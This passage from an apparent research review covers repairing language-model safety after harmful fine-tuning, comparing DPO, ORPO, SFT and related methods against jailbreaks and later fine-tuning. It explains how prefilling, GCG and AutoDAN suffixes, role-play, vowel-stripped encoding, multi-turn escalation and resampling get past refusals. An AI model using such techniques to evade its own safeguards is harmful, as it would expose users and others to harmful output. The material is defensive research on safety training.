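*NeST* (2026) also reuses preparation done on the base model, in this case a map of the neurons involved in safety. Fine-tuning had raised the average attack success rate (ASR) across ten models from 44.5% to 53.8%, and the repair restored safety in all ten.

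### What each repair requires

| Repair | Original safe model | Safety data | Ordinary or task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on refusals | Not needed | Harmful prompts with refusals | Optional, for a retain loss |
| DPO | Optional, as the reference | Preference pairs | Optional, for a retain loss |
| ORPO | Not needed | Preference pairs | Optional, for a retain loss |
| KTO | Optional, as the reference | Answers labelled desirable or undesirable | Optional, for a retain loss |
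| Mask trained with DPO | Needed | Preference pairs | Not needed |
| Copying back weights | Needed | 256 harmful prompts | 256 task prompts and a task test, for the safeguards |
| Curvature-aware restoration | Not needed for the update | About 300 harmful examples | At least 384 task examples |
| TRACE | Needed to train the patch | 5,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers and refusals | 5,000 general examples |

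A provider that did the fine-tuning can meet most of these requirements. For an untrusted third-party model, the host's options depend largely on whether it can identify the model that was fine-tuned. If the uploader names a public base model, the host can download it and check that its weights are close to the uploaded model's. The host can then use TRACE or copy back weights, though the copying would lack the task safeguards. A host that receives many models built on the same base could train one patch and reuse it.

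If the original model is unknown or private, the host can still use SFT, ORPO, KTO, or DPO with the damaged model as its reference. To protect the customized skill, it could write prompts for the task the uploader advertises, check the damaged model's answers for harmful content, and use the harmless ones in a retain loss. These prompts could also supply the data for curvature-aware restoration. But this would also preserve the model's mistakes, and the host would still need some correct answers to measure the retained share of the skill.

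## Does restored safety hold against adversarial prompts?

Restored refusals often fail against deliberate attacks. In the closest test, DPO cut harmful answers to plain requests from 85% to 24% in models whose safety training had been removed, but 45% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker supplied the first words of the answer. No published study appears to have run such attacks on models damaged by harmful fine-tuning and then repaired with preference training. The rest of the evidence comes from intact chat models and base models that had not yet had safety training.

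### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness they call shallow safety alignment. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a set of harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even from a model with no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

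A simple formula shows why this matters for repair:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(continuing after a harmful opening)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a damaged model begins a harmful response 90% of the time and, once it has begun, continues 95% of the time. Its attack success rate (ASR) is then about 86%. A shallow repair lowers the rate of harmful openings to 1% but leaves the continuation rate at 95%. The ASR on direct requests falls to about 1%, which looks like a full recovery, but an attacker who supplies the harmful opening still succeeds 95% of the time. A deeper repair that also lowered the continuation rate to 5% would reduce that attacker's success rate to 5%.

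Ordinary safety training does little to change how likely a model is to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. SFT examples don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on what should follow one. DPO does train on whole harmful answers, but its loss depends on each answer's total log-likelihood, which can fall a lot when only the opening tokens become less likely. Its gradient also shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, so later tokens may change little.

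DPO also seems to leave much of a model's ability to write toxic text in place. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make four pretrained models write less toxic text. Llama 3.1's toxicity score fell from 0.50 to 0.24, but the weight vectors they examined had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after training, where 1 means an identical direction. The reduction came from small shifts across all the neurons in the layers they studied, and the neurons most closely tied to toxicity accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of it. Such small weight changes are what we would expect if DPO redirects a model without removing its abilities, though they don't prove that an attack would bring the toxic text back.

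Even fully restoring the original model's safety might not be enough, because that safety may be shallow too. Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat without any harmful fine-tuning. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%.

### How attacks get past a refusal

A prefilling attack supplies the opening of the model's output, which sets the first factor in the formula to 1. Anyone with the weights can do this, and some commercial interfaces also allow it.

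Other attacks change only the prompt. In a suffix attack, a program searches for text to add to the request that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. GCG, the best-known method, often produces gibberish, while AutoDAN searches for readable text. In role-play and similar attacks, the attacker asks the model to adopt a character or promise to help. Multi-turn attacks begin with harmless questions and escalate. An attacker can also resend the same request with different sampling settings until the reply doesn't open with a refusal.

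Encoded prompts disguise the request, for instance by removing its vowels, so the model may decode it without treating it as harmful. It is less clear that training a model to recover from harmful openings would help against these prompts.

### Training on partly harmful answers

Qi and colleagues tried to make safety deeper by changing the training data. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone. Otherwise, they placed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal and trained the model to refuse from that point. The resulting text switches abruptly from a harmful answer to a refusal, but training on it directly lowers the probability that the model will continue after a harmful opening. A retain loss on ordinary instructions protected the model's usefulness.

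After this training, prefilling attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 2.8% of the time with five prefilled tokens and 4.5% with 40. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests, and repeated sampling's fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Zhao and colleagues built DOOR on the same idea. Its loss is

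L_DOOR = −log π(refusal after k tokens of a harmful answer) + L_NPO

The first term is SFT on the augmented data, and its pull on the refusal does not fade as DPO's does. The second term makes the harmful answer itself less likely. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the refusal tokens that matter most. The weight of a token is

(π_DPO / π_ref)^(1/τ)

where π_DPO is the token's probability under a model already trained with DPO, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and τ is 5 in the main experiments. If DPO made the word "cannot" 32 times as likely at some point in the text, that word would count double.

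Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, both intact chat models, were trained on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions. The original models generated the refusals, and copies fine-tuned to be harmful generated the harmful answers. The table shows the results for Llama in percent. HellaSwag tests common sense, and the last column shows refusals on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal.

| Training | Prefilling ASR | GCG ASR | AutoDAN ASR | Multi-turn ASR | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
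|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| SFT, augmented data | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |

DPO was the weakest of the four methods against prefilling attacks, with three times the attack success rate (ASR) of SFT, though the two were about equal against suffix attacks. The order was the same on Gemma, where prefilling ASR fell from 34.6% to 6.0% with DPO, 1.0% with SFT, 0.9% with DOOR and 0.5% with W-DOOR. DPO also lowered Gemma's accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, the most, from 53.6% to 47.8%, while the other methods left it above 50%.

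Some of DPO's disadvantage may come from its data. Zhao and colleagues trained DPO with and without augmentation but do not specify which version the table shows. Augmentation helped DPO, though less than it helped SFT. Zhao and colleagues also found that DPO made refusals after a harmful opening less likely than they were in the original model. This is likelihood displacement, and it matters for prefilling attacks because they start the model's response with harmful text.

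No method did much against multi-turn attacks on Llama. W-DOOR did best, with seven fewer successful attacks in 94 conversations, but that could be chance. This isn't surprising, since the training data had no multi-turn conversations. A published Llama model trained with representation rerouting, which disrupts the internal signals behind harmful answers, did much better: only 21.3% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. But 33.8% of prefilling attacks still succeeded against it.

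The other attack figures probably understate the risk, because Zhao and colleagues wrote the GCG and AutoDAN attacks against the original models and reused them on the trained ones. A real attacker could tailor the attacks to the trained model. The XSTest figures are also hard to interpret. The original refusal rate of 40.9% seems high for harmless questions. The paper counts 350 of these, but other researchers use 250, and the full test also includes harmful questions. If harmful questions were included, many of the refusals were correct. The rates for DOOR and W-DOOR are also identical on the two models to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.

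The training data are easier to make for realignment than for intact models, because the damaged model can write the harmful answers itself. It is unknown whether the training works as well. A damaged model has learned to continue harmful answers, so it may need more than a few hundred examples to stop.

### ORPO and role-play attacks

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared ORPO with ordinary SFT and with SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is harmful. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, which had not had a chat model's safety training. They tested the models on 2,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak attack set and on StrongREJECT, with 60 prompts in each of seven classes, one of which was direct requests. The table gives the results in percent.

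| Model and test | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WildJailbreak ASR | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama, StrongREJECT ASR | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama, over-refusal | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, WildJailbreak ASR | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, StrongREJECT ASR | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, over-refusal | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
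| Qwen, WildJailbreak ASR | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen, StrongREJECT ASR | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen, over-refusal | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

ORPO improved safety most on prompts that used role-play or similar framings. After SFT, Llama answered 65% of the role-play prompts and 56.7% of those that asked it to begin by agreeing to help. After ORPO, it refused nearly all prompts of both kinds.

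ORPO's objective probably doesn't explain its advantage. Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched, but both forms of SFT used 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary instructions, while ORPO used 11,179 pairs, apparently all about safety. They also set ORPO's λ to 0.1, where it should behave much like SFT. The large gap on Gemma, 44.2% against 3.4%, seems more likely to come from training ORPO on nearly three times as many safety examples, with no ordinary instructions mixed in.

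The same difference could explain why Llama and Gemma did worse on a knowledge test after ORPO than after SFT. On 200 MMLU questions, Llama scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT, where guessing would give 25%. Gemma scored about 45% and 53%. These gaps are only slightly larger than the noise. The same ORPO-trained Qwen scored 49.5% and 57.0% in two measurements with slightly different test code.

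Qwen remained vulnerable to encoded prompts. The base model answered over 70% of them, and after ORPO it still answered 18.3% (11 of 60) of those with the vowels removed. Those 11 made up most of the roughly 16 attacks in all of StrongREJECT that succeeded against the ORPO-trained model.

Nguyen and colleagues connect these patterns to the parts of each model that produce refusals. In Llama after SFT, an attention head, which moves information between tokens, had the largest effect. After ORPO, the effect was spread over MLP layers, which process each token separately. The researchers suggest that attention heads are sensitive to wording, so refusals that depend on them fail when an attacker rephrases the request. In Qwen, MLP layers had the largest effect under every method, and the researchers link this to its resistance to framing and its weakness to encoding. The explanation fits the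 results, but it rests on three models. When the researchers tested it by adjusting single attention heads, the changes either had little effect or made the output incoherent. Qwen's weakness to encoding may instead come from being better at reading encoded text.

One experiment suggests that over-refusal can be reduced with little loss of safety. Weakening the internal refusal signal in the ORPO-trained Gemma during inference cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the share of 250 attacks that succeeded rose from 3.2% to 4.0%.

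Two other studies disagree about how well ORPO resists attacks. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned intact chat models on specialist tasks with six objectives. They conclude that ORPO keeps models the most robust when training is long. Their averages for Llama 3.1 support this only for mathematics, where the ASR was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT and 9.1% with DPO. On engineering, law and cybersecurity, the ASRs for all three objectives were between 10.9% and 12.4%. In the Falcon experiments by Alami and colleagues, models trained with ORPO resisted attacks far less well than those trained with DPO and KTO.

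### Attacks on models repaired with DPO

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, come closest to testing a realigned model. They started with three chat models that other developers had "abliterated", meaning altered to remove refusals. They then used DPO to train LoRA adapters on about 7,400 preference pairs, with the abliterated model as the reference, and repeated each run with three seeds.

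They also tested a staged version of DPO, which works as follows:

1. Compare the stripped model's own answer to each prompt with the safe and unsafe answers. The closer it is to the unsafe one, the harder the pair.
2. Sort the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three groups, with one training stage for each.
3. Within a stage, start with the easiest pairs and admit harder ones at a slowing rate. Half of the group is available after a quarter of the stage.
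4. At the end of each stage, make the current model the new reference.

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for the stripped model, standard DPO and staged DPO. The figures for plain requests are averages over three test sets. The prefilling attacks supplied the first 20 tokens of the answer.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92, 22, 14 | 88, 42, 29 | 68, 24, 10 |
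| Qwen3 8B | 89, 38, 13 | 89, 60, 24 | 69, 32, 13 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 74, 10, 3 | 82, 34, 15 | 67, 16, 3 |

Standard DPO removed 72% of the harmful answers to plain requests on average, but only 48% of those under prefilling, which is consistent with a shallow repair. Staged DPO removed 88% and 74%, respectively. It also made harmful tokens less likely throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it lowered their log-probability by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

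DPO's updates fade under a fixed reference, and the fourth step counters this. Kumar and colleagues saw the gap between safe and unsafe answers jump each time the reference changed. Their comparisons suggest that changing the reference accounts for about half of the benefit under prefilling. The average ASR was 45% with standard DPO, 35% with stages and new references but random order within each stage, 33% with gradual sampling but a fixed reference, and 23% with both gradual sampling and new references.

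The transferred GCG attacks again seem too weak to be a good test. Three other attacks, which adapt to each repaired model, were run on 40 harmful requests. Going by the reported averages, they still succeeded about 40% of the time against Qwen after staged DPO, three times as often as GCG.

Over-refusal stayed below 2% in every model, even as robustness improved. Staged DPO scored 0.9 to 3 points lower on MMLU than standard DPO. These results are encouraging for realignment, but they may not carry over to models trained on harmful answers, because that is different from removing refusals.

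### How much of DPO's lead survives?

Zhang and colleagues tested only direct requests in their head-to-head comparison, so an ASR of zero after DPO tells us little about the second factor in the formula. On intact models, DPO protected clearly less well against prefilling than SFT on augmented data did, and about equally well against suffix attacks. A host that expects prefilling should therefore not choose DPO just because it succeeds on direct requests. Adding partly harmful answers to the training data, or updating the reference model during training, seems to matter more than choosing between DPO and SFT.

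Kumar and colleagues also found a problem with the data behind that lead. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in hh-rlhf as safe. They kept only 12% of the pairs from the two datasets. These results support the suspicion that ORPO and SFT fell behind DPO in the direct comparison because they trained the model to imitate harmful answers.

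### Tests for a realigned model

A realigned model should face the same attacks as the original model, because the original may have been vulnerable too. Suppose prefilling attacks succeed on 50% of requests to the original model, 90% to the damaged model and 50% to the repaired one. The recovered share is 100%, but half of the attacks still work, so both figures are worth reporting.

Which attacks matter depends on who can access the model. If its weights will be public, or its interface lets users write the start of the model's answer, prefilling tests at several lengths are essential. A provider that blocks both can make these tests a lower priority, but they take little effort to run, and Zhao and colleagues found that methods that resisted prefilling mostly also resisted suffix attacks. Every provider should test role-play, encoded and multi-turn prompts, and sample several answers to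 each request. Suffix attacks should target the repaired model itself.

The tests also need many prompts. If none of 60 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 5%. If none of 400 succeeds, the limit is about 0.7%. The tests should also include harmless versions of the same prompts, such as an innocent role-play or an encoded cooking question, because a model could pass every attack test by refusing anything unusual.

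## Does restored safety survive further fine-tuning?

Further fine-tuning can quickly remove safety that earlier training added, even when the new data are harmless. No published study appears to have compared how long safety restored with DPO, ORPO and KTO lasts. One experiment damaged and repaired the same model over several rounds, but it used only ORPO. Most of the other evidence comes from models that were not deliberately damaged before their safety training.

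### Five rounds of damage and repair

Zhang and colleagues damaged and repaired Llama 3.1's safety five times in a row, using ORPO for every step. They used their 390 harmful examples to cause the damage in each round. They ran the whole sequence with each of three repair datasets: safe-rlhf, hh-rlhf, and the same 390 questions with refusals as the preferred answers. Every LoRA addition stayed in the weights, so each final model contained five harmful additions and five protective ones.

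With safe-rlhf, harmful training and repair both became less effective over successive rounds, as the ASR after harmful training fell and the ASR after repair rose. The average score on general benchmarks fell modestly. Zhang and colleagues show the ASRs only in a chart and expect them to stabilize eventually. The gap between the damaged and repaired models also narrowed when the repairs used the original 390 questions.

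The first repair with hh-rlhf lowered the ASR only from 74% to 63%. The original model's ASR was 35%, so the repair reversed 11 of the 39 points of increase, or 28%. In later rounds of harmful training and repair, the ASR stayed at about 77%.

Later training runs must have changed the model's behaviour less than earlier ones did, because a model that responded to every run in the same way would not show this narrowing. Suppose that the ASR starts at 35%, that harmful training always closes 80% of the gap between the current ASR and 80%, and that repair always closes 80% of the gap back to 35%. The ASR after damage would then be 71% in the first round and 72% in the second, and the ASR after repair would be about 42% both times.

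One possible reason is that the model had partly retained the answers from earlier rounds. ORPO at a low λ behaves much like SFT, which makes only small updates for answers that are already likely. Using new examples in every round would test this. Zhang and colleagues point instead to the leftover additions, whose combined effects they consider poorly understood.

The repaired models were less safe to begin with in later rounds, so the weaker damage in those rounds is not good evidence that the repairs had become more durable. DPO produced the lowest ASRs in the single-round comparison, but Zhang and colleagues did not damage those models again, so the experiment can't show how durable DPO's repairs are. Rao and colleagues did damage a realigned model again, but they had repaired it with SFT.

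### Benign fine-tuning after DPO

The closest evidence on DPO comes from a model that had not undergone harmful fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 on safety preferences, which brought its ASR to 0%, and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. The ASR was 66.96% after 100 examples and 67.88% after 5,000. If the test had 330 prompts, as these figures suggest, the difference is three answers. Nearly all of the loss of safety therefore came from the first 100 examples, which amount to 25 updates at the paper's usual settings.

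They ran the same test on the ordinary chat model and on two versions given extra safety training through SFT. The table gives the ASRs after full fine-tuning, in percent.

| Added safety training | Before Alpaca | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 67.0 | 67.9 |

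After 100 examples, the DPO model falls between the two SFT models, but the comparison is not controlled. The SFT runs made more passes over the safety data than DPO did and used a learning rate 20 times as high. Guo and colleagues also do not report how many preference pairs DPO used. The amount of safety data clearly matters, since the two SFT models differ by 26 points, more than either differs from the DPO model. Random variation adds a little more uncertainty. In another of their experiments, 100 random Alpaca examples gave the same two SFT models ASRs of 83.0% and 63.4%, a gap of 19.6 points.

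The results show that DPO does not reliably protect against later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fragility does not depend on any particular alignment algorithm. That seems reasonable for SFT and DPO, the only two algorithms they tested.

These fine-tuning settings were harsh, however. The same 100 examples lowered the MMLU score of the model with 10,000 safety examples from 63.1% to 47.2%, a large loss of general ability for so little training. A customer who used a lower learning rate would probably lose less general ability and less safety.

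On another test, StrongREJECT, benign fine-tuning removed almost all of the gain from extra safety training. The ordinary chat model resisted 44.8% of harmful prompts, SFT on 10,000 safety examples raised this to 90.5%, and further fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it to 47.0%. A safety repair is also added late in a model's training, so it may be similarly easy to remove, but a repaired model could behave differently because its weights also retain the earlier damage.

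### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general explanation for such losses. It argues that language models are elastic, meaning further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. An efficient code can store a token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Lowering the training loss therefore shortens the code for the training data. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it gets the shortest total code by fitting the largest dataset best.

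Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining text, and a much smaller one D₂, such as the safety data. They then add a still smaller third dataset, which stands for later fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the model fits both of the others less well, and they prove that

loss of fit on D₂ ≈ C · (|D₁| / |D₂|) · loss of fit on D₁

where |D| is the size of a dataset and C is a constant. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data and C is 1, fine-tuning that costs 0.0001 bits per token on the pretraining data costs a whole bit per token on the safety data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

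The proof depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, but in practice further fine-tuning happens after the earlier training and usually includes none of the earlier data. It also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. The formula contains only the sizes of the datasets, so it gives no reason to expect safety from DPO to last for a longer or shorter time than safety from SFT.

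Their experiments test two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They saved checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower loss in every case, but on safety data the difference was often tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model changed more easily.

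The second prediction, rebound, is that a more strongly aligned model returns to its pretrained behaviour faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

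They also repeated the experiment with DPO, but used it only to reverse a preference for positive film reviews that the model had learned through SFT. They conclude that the choice of algorithm does not affect elasticity. This goes beyond their evidence, because they never used DPO to create the alignment that later training removed.

In another sentiment experiment, models trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second were elastic in that direction too. If the same applies to safety, a small set of harmful examples would also be easy to override, which fits the finding that ten safety examples can be enough to repair a model.

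### Do stronger repairs fade faster?

Later work supports a rebound but does not clearly support the claim that stronger alignment makes it worse. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained base models in one direction and then in reverse. Performance quickly returned to its starting level, regardless of how long the first stage had lasted.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether fine-tuning returns a model to its pretrained state, and found at most a partial return. They fine-tuned chat models on harmless examples and measured the KL divergence from both the pretrained and the aligned versions. The examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, left Qwen 2.5 closer to its pretrained version (0.14) than to its aligned one (0.25). Examples with medium gradients left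 it about equally far from both, at 0.18 and 0.17. The large-gradient examples also moved Llama 3.1 towards its pretrained version, but it remained much closer to the aligned version (0.14) than to the pretrained one (0.51).

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, provide evidence against the idea that stronger alignment is less durable. They trained a Llama 2 base model to follow instructions, mixing in different amounts of safety data, and then fine-tuned it further. The table gives harmfulness scores in percent. Where they used only part of the safety data, they chose the examples at random.

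| Safety examples | Before further fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 75.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.7 | 56.3 | 76.3 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 41.3 | 66.7 |
| 7,700 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 64.0 |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model trained on the most safety data was the safest, and its safety had declined the least. After harmful fine-tuning, its harmfulness score had risen by 61 points, compared with 55 for the model trained on 1,000 safety examples, but it still ended up safer. The model trained on 1,000 safety examples ended up about as harmful as the one trained on none.

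Guo and colleagues found much the same. After further fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, both Llama and Qwen models were safer if they had been trained on 10,000 safety examples rather than 256. Providers therefore have no good reason to weaken a repair in the hope that it will last longer.

### LoRA and flatter optimization

Using LoRA for the later fine-tuning slows the loss of safety considerably, at least when there are few examples. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). At each step, ASAM shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the training loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss.

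The table gives the ASR in percent after 100 and then 5,000 Alpaca examples. All four models started at 0%.

| Model and safety examples | Full fine-tuning | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 256 | 85.7, 74.8 | 77.6, 67.3 | 24.5, 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 | 59.6, 67.6 | 42.1, 49.4 | 11.0, 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 256 | 72.4, 69.4 | 18.7, 52.1 | 0.1, 21.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 10,000 | 67.5, 57.6 | 24.5, 34.2 | 2.5, 16.7 |

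LoRA gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in every case, but its protection weakened as the amount of further fine-tuning data grew. After further fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the Llama model trained on 256 safety examples still answered well over half of the harmful prompts. More safety training beforehand roughly halved that share.

LoRA also preserved most of the models' general ability, while ASAM did not. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples scored 63.2% on MMLU with LoRA and 35.8% with ASAM. Guo and colleagues do not report how well the models learned the Alpaca task under each method, so some of LoRA's advantage could come from the models learning less. The methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes.

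ASAM's results may be weaker because it makes the loss on the customer's data less sensitive to changes in the weights. The provider needs refusals to be less sensitive to those changes, and ASAM may only partly achieve this.

### Choosing the training examples

Some harmless examples damage safety more than others, so a provider could leave out the most damaging ones. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, training on the 100 least similar examples gave an ASR of 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random ones. A second ranking method was less reliable. It helped two of the three Llama models, but for the one with 10,000 safety examples, its selection gave an ASR of 70.6%, worse than the 63.4% from random examples.

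Bach and colleagues use the size of the gradient instead, which requires no harmful data for comparison. For each batch, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example and drop those with unusually high or low losses, which leaves about 68%.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median size, keeping 20% of the original batch.

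In a test on Dolly's harmless instructions, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 were fine-tuned on 3,000 of 15,000 examples, selected either by gradient size or at random. Qwen's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.1% to 5.8% with medium-gradient examples, 12.7% with random ones and 18.4% with those that had the largest gradients. Llama's rose from 3.2% to 4.9%, 9.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

They also fine-tuned three chat models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. This resembles what a provider faces when a customer keeps returning with new data. The next table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the four stages. O-LoRA is a form of LoRA that keeps the changes for different tasks from overlapping.

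| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

Every run used some form of LoRA, so LoRA alone did not prevent a large loss of safety over several tasks. Selecting examples at random helped much less than selecting them by gradient, which suggests that the benefit did not come simply from training on fewer examples. Models trained on medium-gradient examples performed the tasks about as well as models trained on the full data, or better. Models trained on the smallest-gradient examples were safer than those trained on medium-gradient ones but scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on task performance.

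An average over four stages can hide a serious loss at one of them. The Llama figure of 18.3% has a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between stages. Selection also requires 51% more computation.

The method may work poorly for customers who need short answers. The large-gradient examples in Dolly were mostly classification and short factual questions, with answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 201.7 for the small-gradient examples. Bach and colleagues explain that chat models tend to give long answers, so very short ones require a large change. A company that wants a model to sort complaints into categories would have mostly short answers in its data, and the method would still select a fifth of the examples even if all of them had large gradients.

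### Safety data that lasts

A provider that knows the customer's task can also use it to choose safety data. Hsiung and colleagues argue that safety training lasts longer when its examples differ from the later fine-tuning data. With 5,000 safety examples, the harmfulness score after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 39.7% for the least similar examples and 44.7% for the most similar. The difference reached 10.3 points when they also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. But after training on 100 harmful examples, the score was slightly higher with the least similar safety data than with the most similar, 69.7% against 67.0%. The effect seems too small and uneven for a provider to rely on.

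Mixing safety examples into the customer's data had a larger effect. In the model with all 7,700 safety examples, making safety examples 3% of the Alpaca data lowered the final score from 32.3% to 21.7%. Another method, which ties safe behaviour to a secret trigger that the provider controls, lowered it to 3.7%. Both methods require the provider to control the fine-tuning, so neither helps once a customer has downloaded the model.

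### Testing after each customization

No objective has been shown to give more durable safety than the others. The repeated-rounds experiment tested only ORPO, the DPO results come from an uncontrolled comparison on one model, and there appear to be no comparable results for KTO. Measures that slow the loss of safety have been tested on intact chat models or models with extra safety training, so their effect on repaired models is uncertain.

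A model that passes its safety tests after repair may fail them after further fine-tuning. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples ranged from 0.1% to 85.7%, depending on the model, its earlier safety training and the fine-tuning method. Damage tied to a hidden trigger may also survive realignment.

The provider should run the same safety tests before and after every fine-tuning job, even small ones with harmless data. Comparing each result with the previous one would show which job caused a loss, and comparing it with the first repaired version would catch a gradual decline. If the ASR has risen, a few good refusals may be enough to repair the model again. But the five-round experiment suggests that repeated repairs can become less effective. Where possible, it therefore seems safer to go back to the last version that passed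 and repeat the customization with LoRA, better-chosen examples or added safety data.
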